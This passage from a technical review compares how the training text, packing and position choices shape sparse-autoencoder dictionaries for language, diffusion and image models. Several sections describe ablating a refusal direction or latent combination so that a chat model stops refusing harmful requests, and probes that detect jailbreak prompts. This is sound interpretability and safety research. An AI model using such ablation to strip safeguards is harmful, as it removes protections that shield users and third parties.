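In the GPT-2 comparisons above, changing the training text altered more latents than changing the seed. But those comparisons don't show whether researchers studying a particular behavior would miss it by training a dictionary on the wrong text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this for refusals in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*.

### Two dictionaries for one chat model

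Kissane and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents, the older ReLU design and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, which they treat as web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between users and various chat models. All other settings were the same.

They tested the dictionaries on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a chat model stops refusing harmful requests if one direction is removed from its activations, and refuses harmless ones if that direction is added. To compute it, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activation at the last position of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

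$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}} .$$

Next they passed the same activations through each dictionary and subtracted the average reconstructions. The constant term in the reconstructions cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_j \big(\bar{z}_{j,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{j,\text{harmless}}\big)\, d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $\bar{z}_j$ is its average strength. The number in brackets is the latent's coefficient. A positive coefficient means that the latent is more active after harmful instructions.

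The usual scores gave little warning of what this test would find:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | FVU | Splice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text, but the web-text dictionary still explained three quarters of the variance on chats. The dictionaries differed much more in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction $r$. Kissane and colleagues took the $k$ latents with the largest coefficients (ignoring sign), refitted the coefficients by linear regression, and measured how much of $r$ was still missing. The web-text dictionary needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct $r$ better than the chat dictionary did with one.

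They also looked at the text that most strongly activated each dictionary's top three latents, but they warn that they did this quickly and that their interpretations may be wrong.

| Dictionary | Coefficient | Where the latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.55 | Template tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chats | 0.92 | The same, often after sexual requests |
| Chats | −0.79 | Template tokens after a harmless request |
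| Web text | 1.18 | Template tokens, often after an assistant's reply |
| Web text | 0.99 | Line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | Template tokens after a harmless request |

Finally, Kissane and colleagues picked the latent in each dictionary whose direction was closest to $r$. They removed that direction from the model's activations at every position and layer while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent prevented more refusals than removing the web-text latent, and slightly more than removing $r$ itself. The web-text latent often responds to harmful words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to detect mentions of harm rather than harmful requests. They counted refusals but did not grade the answers, though they read some to check that the model still worked.

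### Template tokens in both training sets

Kissane and colleagues wrapped each web document in Qwen's chat format as a user message, followed by an empty assistant header, so the web-text dictionary did not fail for lack of template tokens. It even learned a latent for the end of harmless requests.

The difference was in the text before the header. A chat model is rarely about to refuse after a news article or a page of code, so the state that precedes a refusal was probably rare at the headers in the web text. A dictionary may not learn a latent for a rare feature. Including a position in the training data therefore isn't enough to capture a feature if the model is hardly ever in the relevant state there.

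Training for longer on the same activations can't make up for features that are missing from them. Koriagin and colleagues note that if tokens were independent, a feature with frequency $p$ would be missing from a set of $U$ activations with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature that occurs on one token in 100 million would be missing from a set of 40 million activations about two thirds of the time.

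The chats probably also had more headers per token, because chat messages tend to be shorter than web documents. Suppose the web text has one header per 1,000 tokens and the model is about to refuse at one header in 1,000. That state then occurs 400 times in 400 million tokens. If the chats have one header per 250 tokens and the model is about to refuse at one header in 50, the state occurs 32,000 times in the same number of tokens. In this made-up case, more frequent headers account for a factor of 4 and more harmful requests for a factor of 20. Cutting the web documents to the length of typical user messages would show how much the number of headers matters.

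### Instructions alone, and chats on the base model

Kissane and colleagues also trained a dictionary on the users' instructions without the replies. With only 100 million tokens, it reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text dictionary did with 400 million. This makes sense if the end of the request is the part that matters. Dropping the replies removes most of the tokens but can keep every request, so the smaller set may have had about as many useful examples as the full chats.

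Another control used dictionaries trained on the base model, the version of Qwen1.5 0.5B before fine-tuning for chat, with the same two texts in the same chat format. A dictionary trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model itself with web text, and it had a latent closer to that direction. Evidently the base model already represents something like "the end of a harmful request" when it reads a chat, even though it hasn't yet learned to refuse such requests.

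The study has limits, most of which Kissane and colleagues point out. They tested one small model with one dictionary design, and trained one dictionary per condition. A single run may miss a latent by chance, as the experiments with different seeds showed. Three dictionaries trained on some form of chat text all beat the one trained on the chat model with web text, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But if the text made no difference, that one would still come last of the four a quarter of the time. The size of the gap is better evidence than the ranking, but measuring how much the gap varies between seeds would require training more dictionaries.

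### Dictionaries from base models applied to chat models

*SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, an earlier study by the same group, changed the model but kept the text the same. It found that dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions. The exceptions were activations with unusually large norms and one whole model, the first-generation Gemma 2B. Because the text didn't change, these findings don't contradict the refusal result, though they may seem to suggest that the training data matters less.

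Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, changed both the text and the model. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Switching the test text from web pages to chats raised FVU by about 5% (apparently percentage points), and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Dictionaries trained directly on chat models and chats had an FVU about 9% lower, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens. The text mattered about twice as much as the model, in line with Kissane and colleagues' base-model control. The exception was Qwen2.5, where neither change raised FVU much. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data. If Qwen1.5 had similar pretraining, a base model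 that has seen fewer conversations might do worse in Kissane and colleagues' control.

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift, and creates few new ones. To test this, they collected web-text tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so it captured some of what fine-tuning had changed. This test isn't very demanding, because two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 already differ by 20% of their squared length, and an ordinary dictionary's error is often smaller than that. The sets of active latents overlapped by only 10% to 50%, which is better evidence that different latents had become active.

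They then repeated the refusal test on Gemma 2 2B, using only the dictionary trained on web text and the base model. They chose the latents that responded most to harmful rather than harmless instructions in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction:

| Latents used | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.51 |

The two studies agree on this measure, since a web-text dictionary again gave a poor reconstruction spread over many latents. Galichin and colleagues allowed only positive weights on the latents, so allowing negative weights as well might have given a closer reconstruction. They also didn't run the test with a dictionary trained on chats, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

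The studies' results differ on controlling the model. Removing the combined direction of the 64 latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as effectively as removing the refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. When Galichin and colleagues instead chose the 64 latents by their activity in the base model, removing the combined direction of those latents cut the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it caused almost no refusals. Only five latents were in both groups of 64.

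If an activation changes by $r$, removing a direction with cosine $c$ to $r$ leaves a fraction $1-c^2$ of the change along $r$. With a cosine of 0.51, 74% of the change remains, yet the model stopped refusing. This suggests that much of the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts has little to do with the decision to refuse. If so, a dictionary can capture the part that affects refusal and still reconstruct $r$ poorly. A web-text dictionary and 64 latents may be enough for someone who wants to switch refusals off, but Kissane and colleagues' result is more relevant to someone who wants to find and read one latent that signals a coming refusal.

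### Larger models and wider dictionaries

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest test on a larger model, comparing dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for this model were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, much like Kissane and colleagues' web-text dictionary. Smith and colleagues trained new dictionaries on chats alone and fine-tuned the original ones on chats. These dictionaries used JumpReLU, a newer design than Kissane and colleagues' ReLU.

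The task was to detect prompts in which the user wanted something harmful, including prompts that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). The test set contained new jailbreaks as well as harmless requests that looked harmful. Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, with classifiers that used only one or a few latents. The probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new kinds of prompt. Including chat data in the dictionary's training set clearly improved the best single latent, but closed only about half of its gap to the probe.

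Chat data did much less to restore information that the dictionary had lost. A probe trained on the original dictionary's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the activations. With a fine-tuned dictionary, the gap was 0.039, about a fifth smaller. Chat data may help here mainly by gathering information about harmful intent into fewer latents.

Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. Under the frequency argument, more examples of harmful requests should have helped, unless the chats already had enough. Noise between training runs could also have hidden a small gain.

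The choice of text might matter less for a much wider dictionary. Kissane and colleagues suggested testing this with public dictionaries of up to a million latents. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents, 64 times as many latents and 340 times as many tokens as in the refusal study. It contained latents that control whether a fine-tuned chat model behaves in broadly harmful ways, which is good evidence that safety research doesn't always need a dictionary trained on chats. However, these latents represent personas, such as a toxic character, and such characters are common in pretraining documents, while examples of a chat model about to refuse a user are much rarer. Wang and colleagues also used only one dictionary, so we don't know whether one trained on chats would have found more.

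In medicine, even wide dictionaries seem to benefit from training on matching text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries of up to about a million latents on medical questions and answers, and these explained 15% to 20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope dictionaries. Most people also use dictionaries far smaller than Wang and colleagues'. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, trained on pretraining data even for the chat model, have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents, much closer to the size in the refusal study.

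### Reproducibility and the amount of text needed

Text that suits one purpose can be worse for another. Cho and colleagues trained dictionaries on two base models from the Pythia family, neither fine-tuned to follow instructions. For Pythia 2.8B, the sharing rate between seeds was 22% with the instruction datasets Alpaca and Open-Instruct, which falls between the rates mentioned earlier for the model's own text (29%) and FLAN (13%). Cho and colleagues suggest that a dictionary is less reproducible when the text is unfamiliar to the model. For Pythia 1.4B, though, Alpaca and Open-Instruct matched the model's own text at 71%, and only FLAN was lower, at 61%. With two seeds per condition, this is modest evidence that chats might give less reproducible dictionaries for a base model.

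The choice between ordinary web collections seems to matter less for reproducibility. Across five other models, the rates for the Pile and FineWeb differed by at most 3.4 percentage points. The low match between the Pile and RedPajama in GPT-2 showed that two collections can give equally reproducible dictionaries and still favor different latents.

The amount of data needed also varies with the kind of text. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B with web pages, mathematical text or Python code, always using 640 million training examples, counting repeats. For web pages and code, 40 million different activations, each used 16 times, were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. Mathematical text needed 80 million. The best dictionaries explained 68% of the variance on web pages, 67% on mathematics and 72% on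 code, each tested on the kind of text it was trained on. An amount of data chosen for web pages may therefore be too small for other text, although these scores don't measure how the features differed.

### Choosing latents on one text and using them on another

The text used to search a finished dictionary also matters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2. They chose the best latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, then tested them on four other datasets. They didn't vary the dictionary's training text, so their results don't directly support or contradict the refusal study.

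At layer 31, the best latents classified about 80% of the SQuAD questions correctly, compared with about 90% for linear probes. Several latents did well on equations with missing variables, and a few matched the probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD, but they did badly on yes/no questions from BoolQ. Some latents did well on questions about real and invented celebrities, where the probe did badly. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

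Searching on SQuAD also missed good latents that were in the dictionary. At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found other latents that worked well on the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities when they searched with those datasets directly. So a researcher who finds no good latent for a behavior should repeat the search with other kinds of prompt before concluding that the dictionary's training text is the cause. The refusal study also chose its top latents with only 64 pairs of instructions, so a different set of harmful requests might have led to other choices in either dictionary.

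## Do context length and the packing of documents matter?

Even when the text is well chosen, sequence length limits what a dictionary can learn, because the dictionary trains only on the states the model reaches while processing each sequence. Gao and colleagues used 64-token sequences for all their dictionaries, including the one for GPT-4, and acknowledged that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior. A token in such a sequence has about 32 tokens before it on average. Suppose a user pastes in a 3,000-token contract and then asks a question about it. No 64-token sequence contains both the question and the start of the contract, so a feature that depends on both never occurs in the training data.

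Longer sequences don't necessarily solve this if the experimenter packs several documents into each one. Take a token that is number $p$ in its document and number $b$ in the packed sequence. Through attention, it can draw on

$$\min(p, b) \ \text{tokens of its own document} \quad \text{and} \quad b - \min(p, b) \ \text{tokens of other text},$$

counting itself among the first group. If a chat of 300 tokens starts at position 1,001, its last token can draw on the whole chat and on 1,000 unrelated tokens. If a longer chat is cut after its 800th token, the next token becomes the first of a new sequence and has nothing before it.

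When documents are packed into one context, unrelated text from earlier documents has some effect on the activations in later ones, unless the experimenter blocks attention between documents. The effect may be small, because models learn to attend mostly to relevant tokens and to attention sinks.

### Reconstruction error at later positions

Two sets of dictionaries from 2024 show that reconstruction error depends on a token's position, even within ordinary sequence lengths. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, and suggested that activations contain more features as the context grows.

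Lieberum and colleagues measured error over sequences of 1,024 tokens in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out special tokens. In the residual stream, error rose steeply over the first few tokens and then more and more slowly. For attention head outputs, it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. For the feed-forward network, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. They suggest that attention makes more use of distant context, while feed-forward networks do more local work, such as recognizing short phrases. Splice loss was too noisy to show a clear effect of position, though it seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens.

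A dictionary tested on 64-token sequences therefore gets a larger share of easy early positions than one tested on 1,024-token sequences.

Some latents also respond to position itself. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active latents in GPT-2 small were one that was more active later in the sequence and one that was more active earlier. When training sequences are 64 tokens long, "later" means something like position 60, although GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens.

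### Contexts longer than the training sequences

A dictionary can fail badly past its training length if the way the model represents earlier positions doesn't extend to later ones. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, an informal research note from 2024, examines a dictionary trained on these sums from sequences of 128 tokens. About 50 of its 24,576 latents represent position, and most of those cover a range of neighboring positions.

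Beyond position 128, the dictionary received position vectors that were absent from its training data. Latents for earlier positions became active again, and latents for particular tokens responded to the wrong ones. For example, a latent that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also responded to "leep" late in the text. The reconstruction error became larger than the error from using a random vector of similar norm.

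This failure may matter little for newer models, many of which use rotary embeddings. These encode position inside the attention step instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. According to the note, dictionaries for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, don't seem to have the same problem. The note also suggests that training the GPT-2 dictionary a little more on longer sequences might fix it, but doesn't test this.

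*Llama Scope* (2024) gives a more relevant test, because Llama 3.1 8B also uses rotary embeddings. The dictionaries were trained on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens and tested on 166 long documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The increase had levelled off by then. The test documents came from a different collection, so some of the 12% may be due to the text rather than its length.

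On average, the dictionaries kept working at eight times their training length. But a complete failure on rare states that arise only after thousands of tokens would barely change the average, as with the failure on template tokens in the earlier example.

### FAST: one conversation per sequence

*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the most extensive test of packing. They argue that packing suits base models but damages dictionaries for chat models. Their alternative, Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), puts each conversation into the model's chat format and runs the model on it separately. FAST still shuffles the activations in a buffer before training the dictionary.

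Li and colleagues compared three training sets:

- **Separate chats** (FAST), each cut only if it exceeded 8,192 tokens.
- **Packed chats**, from the same collection of about 4.8 million conversations, joined and cut into sequences of 2,048 tokens.
- **Packed web text**, from the Pile, also in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

They trained each dictionary on 40.96 million tokens and tested seven chat models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At several layers of each model, they trained dictionaries with both the older ReLU design and JumpReLU. They then measured squared error on 5,000 other conversations and scored special tokens separately. They counted role names such as "user" as special tokens.

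The headline result for FAST is a "log-scaled" special-token error of 0.65, compared with 5.20 for the baseline. These are base-2 logarithms, so the actual errors are about 1.6 and 36.7, a 23-fold difference. However, the baseline uses packed web text, so the comparison changes the data as well as the packing. Packed chats had an error of about 2.8, so switching from web text to chats reduced the error 13-fold, and unpacking the chats reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

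The table converts the results at layer 18 of the two largest models into multiples of FAST's error. The first row shows the main comparison.

| Model and design | All tokens: packed web text | All tokens: packed chats | Special tokens: packed web text | Special tokens: packed chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ReLU | 1.5 | 1.06 | 23 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, JumpReLU | 6.0 | 5.0 | 54 | 3.2 |
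| Llama 3.1 8B, ReLU | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JumpReLU | 4.1 | 0.99 | 32 | 4.0 |

Only the comparison with packed chats isolates the effect of packing. Across all models, layers and sizes, FAST had lower special-token error in 77 of the 80 such comparisons and lower overall error in 65. For ReLU dictionaries, the median improvement in overall error was only about 2%.

The JumpReLU results vary much more. At layer 4 of Llama 3.2 3B, the smaller FAST dictionary had 23 times the overall error of the one trained on packed chats, but at the last tested layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the smaller packed-chat dictionary had 71 times the error of the FAST one. Li and colleagues list a single seed, so some of these gaps may reflect unstable training. They also don't report L0, and the JumpReLU dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B in the table has an error about 9,000 times smaller than its ReLU counterpart,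 which suggests it may use very many latents per token. If packing also changes L0, a lower error doesn't necessarily mean a better dictionary.

Lower reconstruction error didn't always preserve the model's predictions better either. Li and colleagues replaced activations with JumpReLU reconstructions and used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed. FAST gave the lowest divergence in 11 of 12 cases. In the other, layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, FAST's reconstruction error was a sixth of the error with packed chats, but its divergence was 1.7 times higher overall and about 50 times higher at special tokens.

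### Does the test favor FAST?

Each test conversation starts at the beginning of a sequence, so the test conversations resemble FAST's training data more than packed chats. This is the right test for studying ordinary chats, since a chat model doesn't normally process an unrelated conversation first. But it can't show that attention to unrelated text causes the difference, because packing also changes which tokens come at the start of a sequence.

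That could matter a great deal in Qwen, whose chat format has no separate BOS token. A conversation processed alone begins with the marker that opens a turn, so the first token, which usually has a massive activation, is also a special token. Packed training produces one first position per 2,048 tokens, or 20,000 in the whole training set. If conversations averaged 512 tokens, FAST would produce about 80,000. Llama's format puts BOS before the first marker, so the first token there is one that Li and colleagues don't include in their list of special tokens.

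Several results fit this explanation. In ReLU dictionaries, packing typically multiplied special-token error by about 4 in Qwen models but by only 1.3 in Llama models. In a FAST dictionary for Qwen2.5 3B, the strongest latent on the opening marker had an average strength of 248, compared with between 3 and 5 for the strongest latents on the role names and the closing marker. In Qwen2.5 7B, 16.6% of the latents trained on packed chats exceeded a strength of 10 somewhere in a test sample, compared with 1.0% for FAST. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did under either method. Li and colleagues call latents this strong unstable, but they may simply be slightly aligned with a massive activation that the dictionary has not learned to represent with one dedicated latent.

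Lieberum and colleagues had met this problem when they trained dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They put the same user header before every document but left the header tokens out of training, because those tokens had much larger norms and were identical every time.

The scoring formula also gives openings extra weight. Li and colleagues average the error within each conversation and then over conversations, so the first token counts for 1% of the score of a 100-token conversation but only 0.05% of the score of a 2,000-token one. Averaging over all tokens instead would give short conversations, and therefore openings, less influence. Leaving out the first few positions would show how much of FAST's advantage remains in the rest of the chat.

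A longer maximum length doesn't explain FAST's advantage over packing. When Li and colleagues cut FAST's conversations at 2,048 tokens, the length of the packed sequences, the error for one Llama 3.1 8B dictionary rose by only about 10%. The dictionary trained on packed chats still had 1.5 times the overall error of this shorter version and 6 times its special-token error. But 96.6% of the conversations already had at most 2,048 tokens, so this result doesn't show that long contexts are unimportant.

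### Is packing just noise?

Li and colleagues explain the damage through gradients, the directions in which training changes the dictionary's weights. They write the gradient from a packed conversation as

$$g_{\text{packed}} = g_{\text{separate}} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the effect of the unrelated text. They assume that $\epsilon$ averages about zero and is uncorrelated with $g_{\text{separate}}$. Packing then leaves the average gradient unchanged but adds variance, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio

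$$\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)} .$$

This assumption is hard to reconcile with their claim that packing makes a dictionary learn spurious features. If $\epsilon$ averages zero for every setting of the weights, packed and separate chats have the same average gradient, and so the same best dictionaries. Packing would then only slow training, and more tokens or larger batches should make up for it. The experiment trained each dictionary on just 40.96 million tokens, which is too few to rule this out.

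The assumption probably doesn't hold, however. Suppose that unrelated text changes an activation from $x$ to $x + n$, where $n$ averages zero and has nothing to do with $x$. Squared error depends on products of activation values, and their average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+n)(x+n)^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] + \mathbb{E}[nn^\top].$$

The dictionary can now lower its loss by reconstructing the disturbance $n$ too, so the best directions may change even if $n$ averages zero. At the start of a conversation, $n$ is unlikely to average zero, because packing puts a token that would have been an attention sink in the middle of a sequence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that violating the assumption could introduce bias. Such a bias would be better support than their noise argument for their conclusion that packing changes features.

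Li and colleagues also tested the effect of unrelated text directly, by putting 512 random tokens from another corpus before each conversation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training fell from 0.50 to 0.28, and after 100 steps it was 0.20 instead of 0.37. It also fell in Qwen2.5 7B, though by very little at some steps. But 100 steps is a tiny part of a 320,000-step training run, and the experiment measured only the gradients. They don't report the reconstruction error or the features of a finished dictionary trained this way. The random text also moves the conversation's opening away from the first position, so even this test doesn't separate the effect of attention to unrelated text from the effect of losing a sink. Packing conversations while blocking attention between them would help isolate the effect of unrelated text.

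### The quality of the latents

To compare how easy the latents were to interpret, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o read the five texts that most strongly activated each latent and rate the pattern from 1 to 5. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of latents scoring 4 or 5 was 21.1% with FAST, 10.2% with packed chats and 7.0% with packed web text. Unpacking the chats made more difference to this share than switching from packed web text to packed chats, which was not true of the headline error. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share was 23.5% with FAST and less than 11% with either alternative.

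This is the best evidence in the study that packing affects the features themselves, but the ratings are fairly crude. A latent can score 4 with one or two exceptions among its five texts. The ratings also cover only the strongest activations, so they give little information about what a latent does when it is weakly active. Without several seeds per method, it is hard to judge how much the shares would vary between runs.

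For chat models, processing conversations separately still seems the better default, and it needn't lengthen training. Li and colleagues' training runs were about 15% to 21% shorter with FAST than with packed web text. They suggest that attention to unrelated text might even help dictionaries for base models, but they didn't compare packed web text with separate web documents.

### Changing special-token latents

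Li and colleagues also examined whether latents for special tokens influence a model's answers. For each special token, they used 1,000 instructions to find the latent with the highest average peak strength. They then increased that latent by amounts from 15 to 200 while the model answered 10 other questions, and described the results for three of those questions in detail.

In Qwen2.5 7B, moderate increases, mostly between 25 and 100, made answers longer and more structured. Larger increases led to invented facts, repetition or a switch of language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the useful range was narrower, about 15 to 25, and the improvement was slight. When asked in Chinese about the main differences between a hammer and a magnet, the unmodified Qwen model gave a short paragraph about their properties and functions. With an increase of 100, it added background and a numbered list but named the same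 two differences.

Li and colleagues judged the answers by reading them and gave no quality scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They report no blind ratings and no comparison with equally large changes to other latents, which might also have made the answers longer. The lay summary of *Breaking the Block* still presents the method as a way to directly improve text generation.

It is also unclear what the Qwen latent represents. Its average peak was about 40 on the opening marker and 37 on "user", while no other latent listed for those tokens averaged above 6. It could represent the start of a user's turn, or it could equally be the dictionary's main latent for massive activations. Measuring its strength at later user turns, where the same tokens no longer come first, would help distinguish the two.

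## What does a dictionary trained on one kind of position find?

A position-specific dictionary trains only on positions with one role, such as the last token of a prompt or the assistant header, whereas most training masks drop a few positions and keep the rest. A state that occurs only at those positions becomes much more common in the training data, as with the harm signal on five template tokens. But the dictionary gets fewer examples and learns nothing about other positions.

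Training at only one position can leave a dictionary severely short of examples. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) trained a dictionary of 12,288 latents for Llama 3.2 3B on 134,218 harmful and harmless prompts, then looked for refusal latents only at the token that closes the user's message. Training only at that token would have given one example per prompt, or about 11 per latent. Koriagin and colleagues' web-text dictionaries needed about 1,250 different activations per latent to come close to their best score.

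### Masked and visible positions in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model is trained on text in which a random fraction of the tokens has been replaced by a mask token, and it learns to predict the missing ones. To generate text, it starts from a row of masks and fills them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. Attention runs in both directions, so a masked position can draw on the text before and after it.

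Masked and visible positions hold different information. The input at a masked position is always the same token, so the activations at two masked positions can differ only because of their place and context. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) translated the activations of a small diffusion model, MDLM, into predicted tokens. At visible positions, more than 80% of the predictions matched the final text by the middle of the network. At masked positions, only 3.6% of the last layer's predictions matched at the start of generation, rising to 53.1% at the end, so a masked position holds a prediction that develops as the text fills in.

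In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hid a random fraction of the tokens in each text, then trained one dictionary only on the masked positions and another only on the visible ones. They did this for two diffusion models, Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B. Both kinds of dictionary were TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, trained at the same six layers on the same collection of text, with a budget of 150 million tokens.

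The masked fraction $t$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so each role supplies about half of all positions. But the surrounding text may differ, because heavily masked texts supply most of the masked positions. If all positions are pooled, the average masked fraction in the text around a masked position is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 t \cdot t \, dt}{\int_0^1 t \, dt} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and around a visible position it is 1/3. The training formula in *DLM-Scope* averages within each text first, which would remove this difference, but the description of the training setup treats every position as one example.

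Wang, Jiang and colleagues plot reconstruction scores for both dictionaries and call the results strong, but they don't conclude that either one reconstructs better. Their measure is lenient because it divides the error by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance, so anything that all activations have in common counts as explained. Dream's makers built it from Qwen2.5, so it may have inherited the dominant direction of Qwen's massive activations. Both dictionaries could then score well while missing much of how the activations vary.

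Splice loss is hard to interpret too. In Dream's early layers, inserting dictionaries with few active latents lowered the model's loss, an effect that was weak or absent in ordinary language models. A reconstruction that improves the predictions has still changed the computation, so a low splice loss here isn't good evidence that the reconstruction is accurate. The splice also seems to cover every position, so each dictionary would have to reconstruct positions of a kind it wasn't trained on.

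**Steering.** The clearest comparison comes from steering, in which an experimenter adds a latent's direction to the activations to push the output toward a concept. In Dream, Wang, Jiang and colleagues did this at all positions in each of 30 generation steps, starting from neutral openings such as "Once upon a time". Their score is

$$S = C + 0.3\,P ,$$

where $C$ is the gain in how strongly the text expresses the concept and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model. The table gives $S$ for dictionaries with 80 active latents, next to the score for ordinary dictionaries on Qwen2.5 7B.

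| Layer | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream, trained on visible positions | Dream, trained on masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The masked-position dictionary was clearly better for steering at layers 14 and 23, and the visible-position one at layer 27. At layer 23, the masked-position latents moved the text further toward the concept (a gain of 0.35 against 0.26) and raised perplexity by about the same amount. At layer 14, the two moved the text about equally far, but the visible-position latents raised perplexity by 64% and the masked-position latents by 37%. Averaged over the six layers, the concept gain was almost identical, at 0.22 for masked and 0.21 for visible positions.

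The results for LLaDA don't follow the same pattern. At layer 26, the second deepest layer tested (as layer 23 is in Dream), the visible-position dictionary did better (0.20 against 0.17). This is surprising because Wang, Jiang and colleagues steered LLaDA only at masked positions, which would seem to favor the masked-position dictionary. The table has no margins of error. The two dictionaries also contain different latents, so the scores compare how well each set steers the model, not how well each represents a given concept. It's therefore too early to say that one role gives better latents for steering at a particular depth.

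*DLM-Scope* doesn't include a dictionary trained on all positions of the same texts, which would have shown whether separating the roles helps. Its appendix states, without reporting a test, that using every valid position makes better use of the data than training on any single position. Zhou and colleagues trained dictionaries on four diffusion models across all masking rates and don't report separating positions by role. For some attributes, such as topic, the relevant latents were active mostly at masked positions during the early and middle steps, with a masked share of 0.55 to 0.80. How strongly this ties the latents to masked positions depends on how many positions were masked at those steps. Still, it suggests that a dictionary can learn what the model predicts at masked positions without specialising in them.

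Wang, Jiang and colleagues also tracked latents as Dream worked through 800 school mathematics problems. When the model filled in its most confident positions first, the strongest latents at masked positions changed early and then settled, and the model solved 56% to 59% of the problems. When it filled positions in random order, the latents changed less and the model solved 8%. They found that masked-position dictionaries trained on Dream's base version worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version, except at layer 27.

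### Summary tokens and patches in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many designs add a token called CLS, which collects information about the whole image. Like the last token of a prompt, CLS supplies only one training example per input.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), a study of model pruning, comes closest to a matched comparison. An appendix reports results for dictionaries trained on the last layer of DeiT-III, an image classifier. The FVU was 0.007 for a dictionary trained on CLS alone, 0.053 for one trained on patches and 0.052 for one trained on all tokens. How to interpret this gap depends on which tokens were used for scoring. If all three dictionaries were scored on CLS, the patch dictionary explained almost 95% of the variance at a kind of position it was not trained on, and training on CLS removed most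 of the remaining error. If each was scored on the kind of token it was trained on, the gap may only reflect that CLS is easier to reconstruct.

The CLS dictionary scored better, but about 86% of its 24,576 latents were dead, compared with 37% when Zhang trained on all tokens. That leaves roughly 3,500 live latents instead of 15,500, although many of the 15,500 may be useful only for patches.

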